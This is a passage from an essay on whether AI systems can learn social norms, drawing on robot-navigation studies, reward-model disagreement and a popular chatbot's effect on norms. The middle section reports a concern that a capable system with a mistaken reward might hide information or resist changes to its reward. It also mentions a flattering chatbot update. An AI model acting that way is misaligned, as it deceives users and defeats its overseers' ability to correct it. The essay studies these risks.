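The landlord's tenant would benefit if tenants had a say in the standard for letters. But negotiated norms can also be unjust, because people with little power in a community often have little power in negotiations. And a standard that everyone accepts may give very little guidance on hard cases. The proposal is philosophical, and the paper doesn't test whether such negotiations would produce standards that a machine could follow.

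### When people can't step aside

Pedestrians can glare at a robot, walk around it or complain to its owner, and in most of the experiments a researcher could stop it. Norms work partly because people can object when someone breaks them. In the simulated groups with silly rules, rule-breakers complied only when the bystander was someone who punished violations.

People's objections might not restrain a much more capable system. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a machine built to want to comply wouldn't need the threat of punishment. But a machine's motivations come from its training, and reward models trained on the same ratings disagreed about new answers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a system whose reward differs from what people intended has a conflict of interest with them. A powerful system might then hide information or resist changes to its reward.

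Norms restrain large companies to some extent, even though these companies are far more powerful than any of their customers. When Google's software labeled photographs of Black people as gorillas, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expect that the company was hurt by the reactions of its users, investors, advertisers and employees. But a company depends on those people, whereas whoever builds and deploys an AI system decides, at least at first, how much it depends on the people who disapprove of it.

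Errors in a corridor are also visible and easy to undo. If Vulcan had kept left, the researcher walking with it would have noticed after a few encounters, and the worst result would have been a few seconds of awkwardness. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. If each asked one question a week and one answer in 100,000 was harmful, 12,000 people a week would get a harmful answer, and most would see only their own. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days, but it couldn't undo decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

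The worst mistakes are the hardest to learn from. Shiarlis and colleagues could record rude driving in a simulator and teach the robot to avoid it, but nobody can safely record a catastrophe made possible by a technology that doesn't exist yet. Language models have some knowledge to start from, because their training data describes many disasters, real and imagined. Still, Shah's plan requires the machine to get the most serious prohibitions right the first time.

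### A norm that moves with the machine

A widely used AI also changes the norms it is supposed to follow. When the robotic wheelchair Vulcan kept right, pedestrians moved right as well, though the wheelchair may not have been the cause. A popular chatbot could change norms about much more than where people walk.

Many people now expect a letter of condolence to have taken its writer some effort. A chatbot breaks no norm by writing one when asked for help. But if enough people ask, recipients will stop assuming that effort went into such letters, and fewer writers will feel obliged to make any. A later system that learns from people's behavior at that point will find no norm about effort. It will comply perfectly with the norms that remain, and the expectation of effort will have disappeared without any recorded violation.

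A developer could prevent this by fixing the norms at a certain date. But norms also change for good reasons, and a system whose norms were fixed a century ago would now enforce rules that most people find appalling. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that static documents such as constitutions are not enough and that AI systems must adapt as a society's norms change. A system that adapts, however, can drift along with changes it has caused.

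Telling the two kinds of change apart would require evidence from people the system hasn't influenced. Before a system spreads, researchers could ask people what behavior they object to, then ask again afterward and compare their answers with those of people who hardly use it. But more than a billion people use such systems every week, so the comparison group is shrinking, and the people left in it still read what users write.
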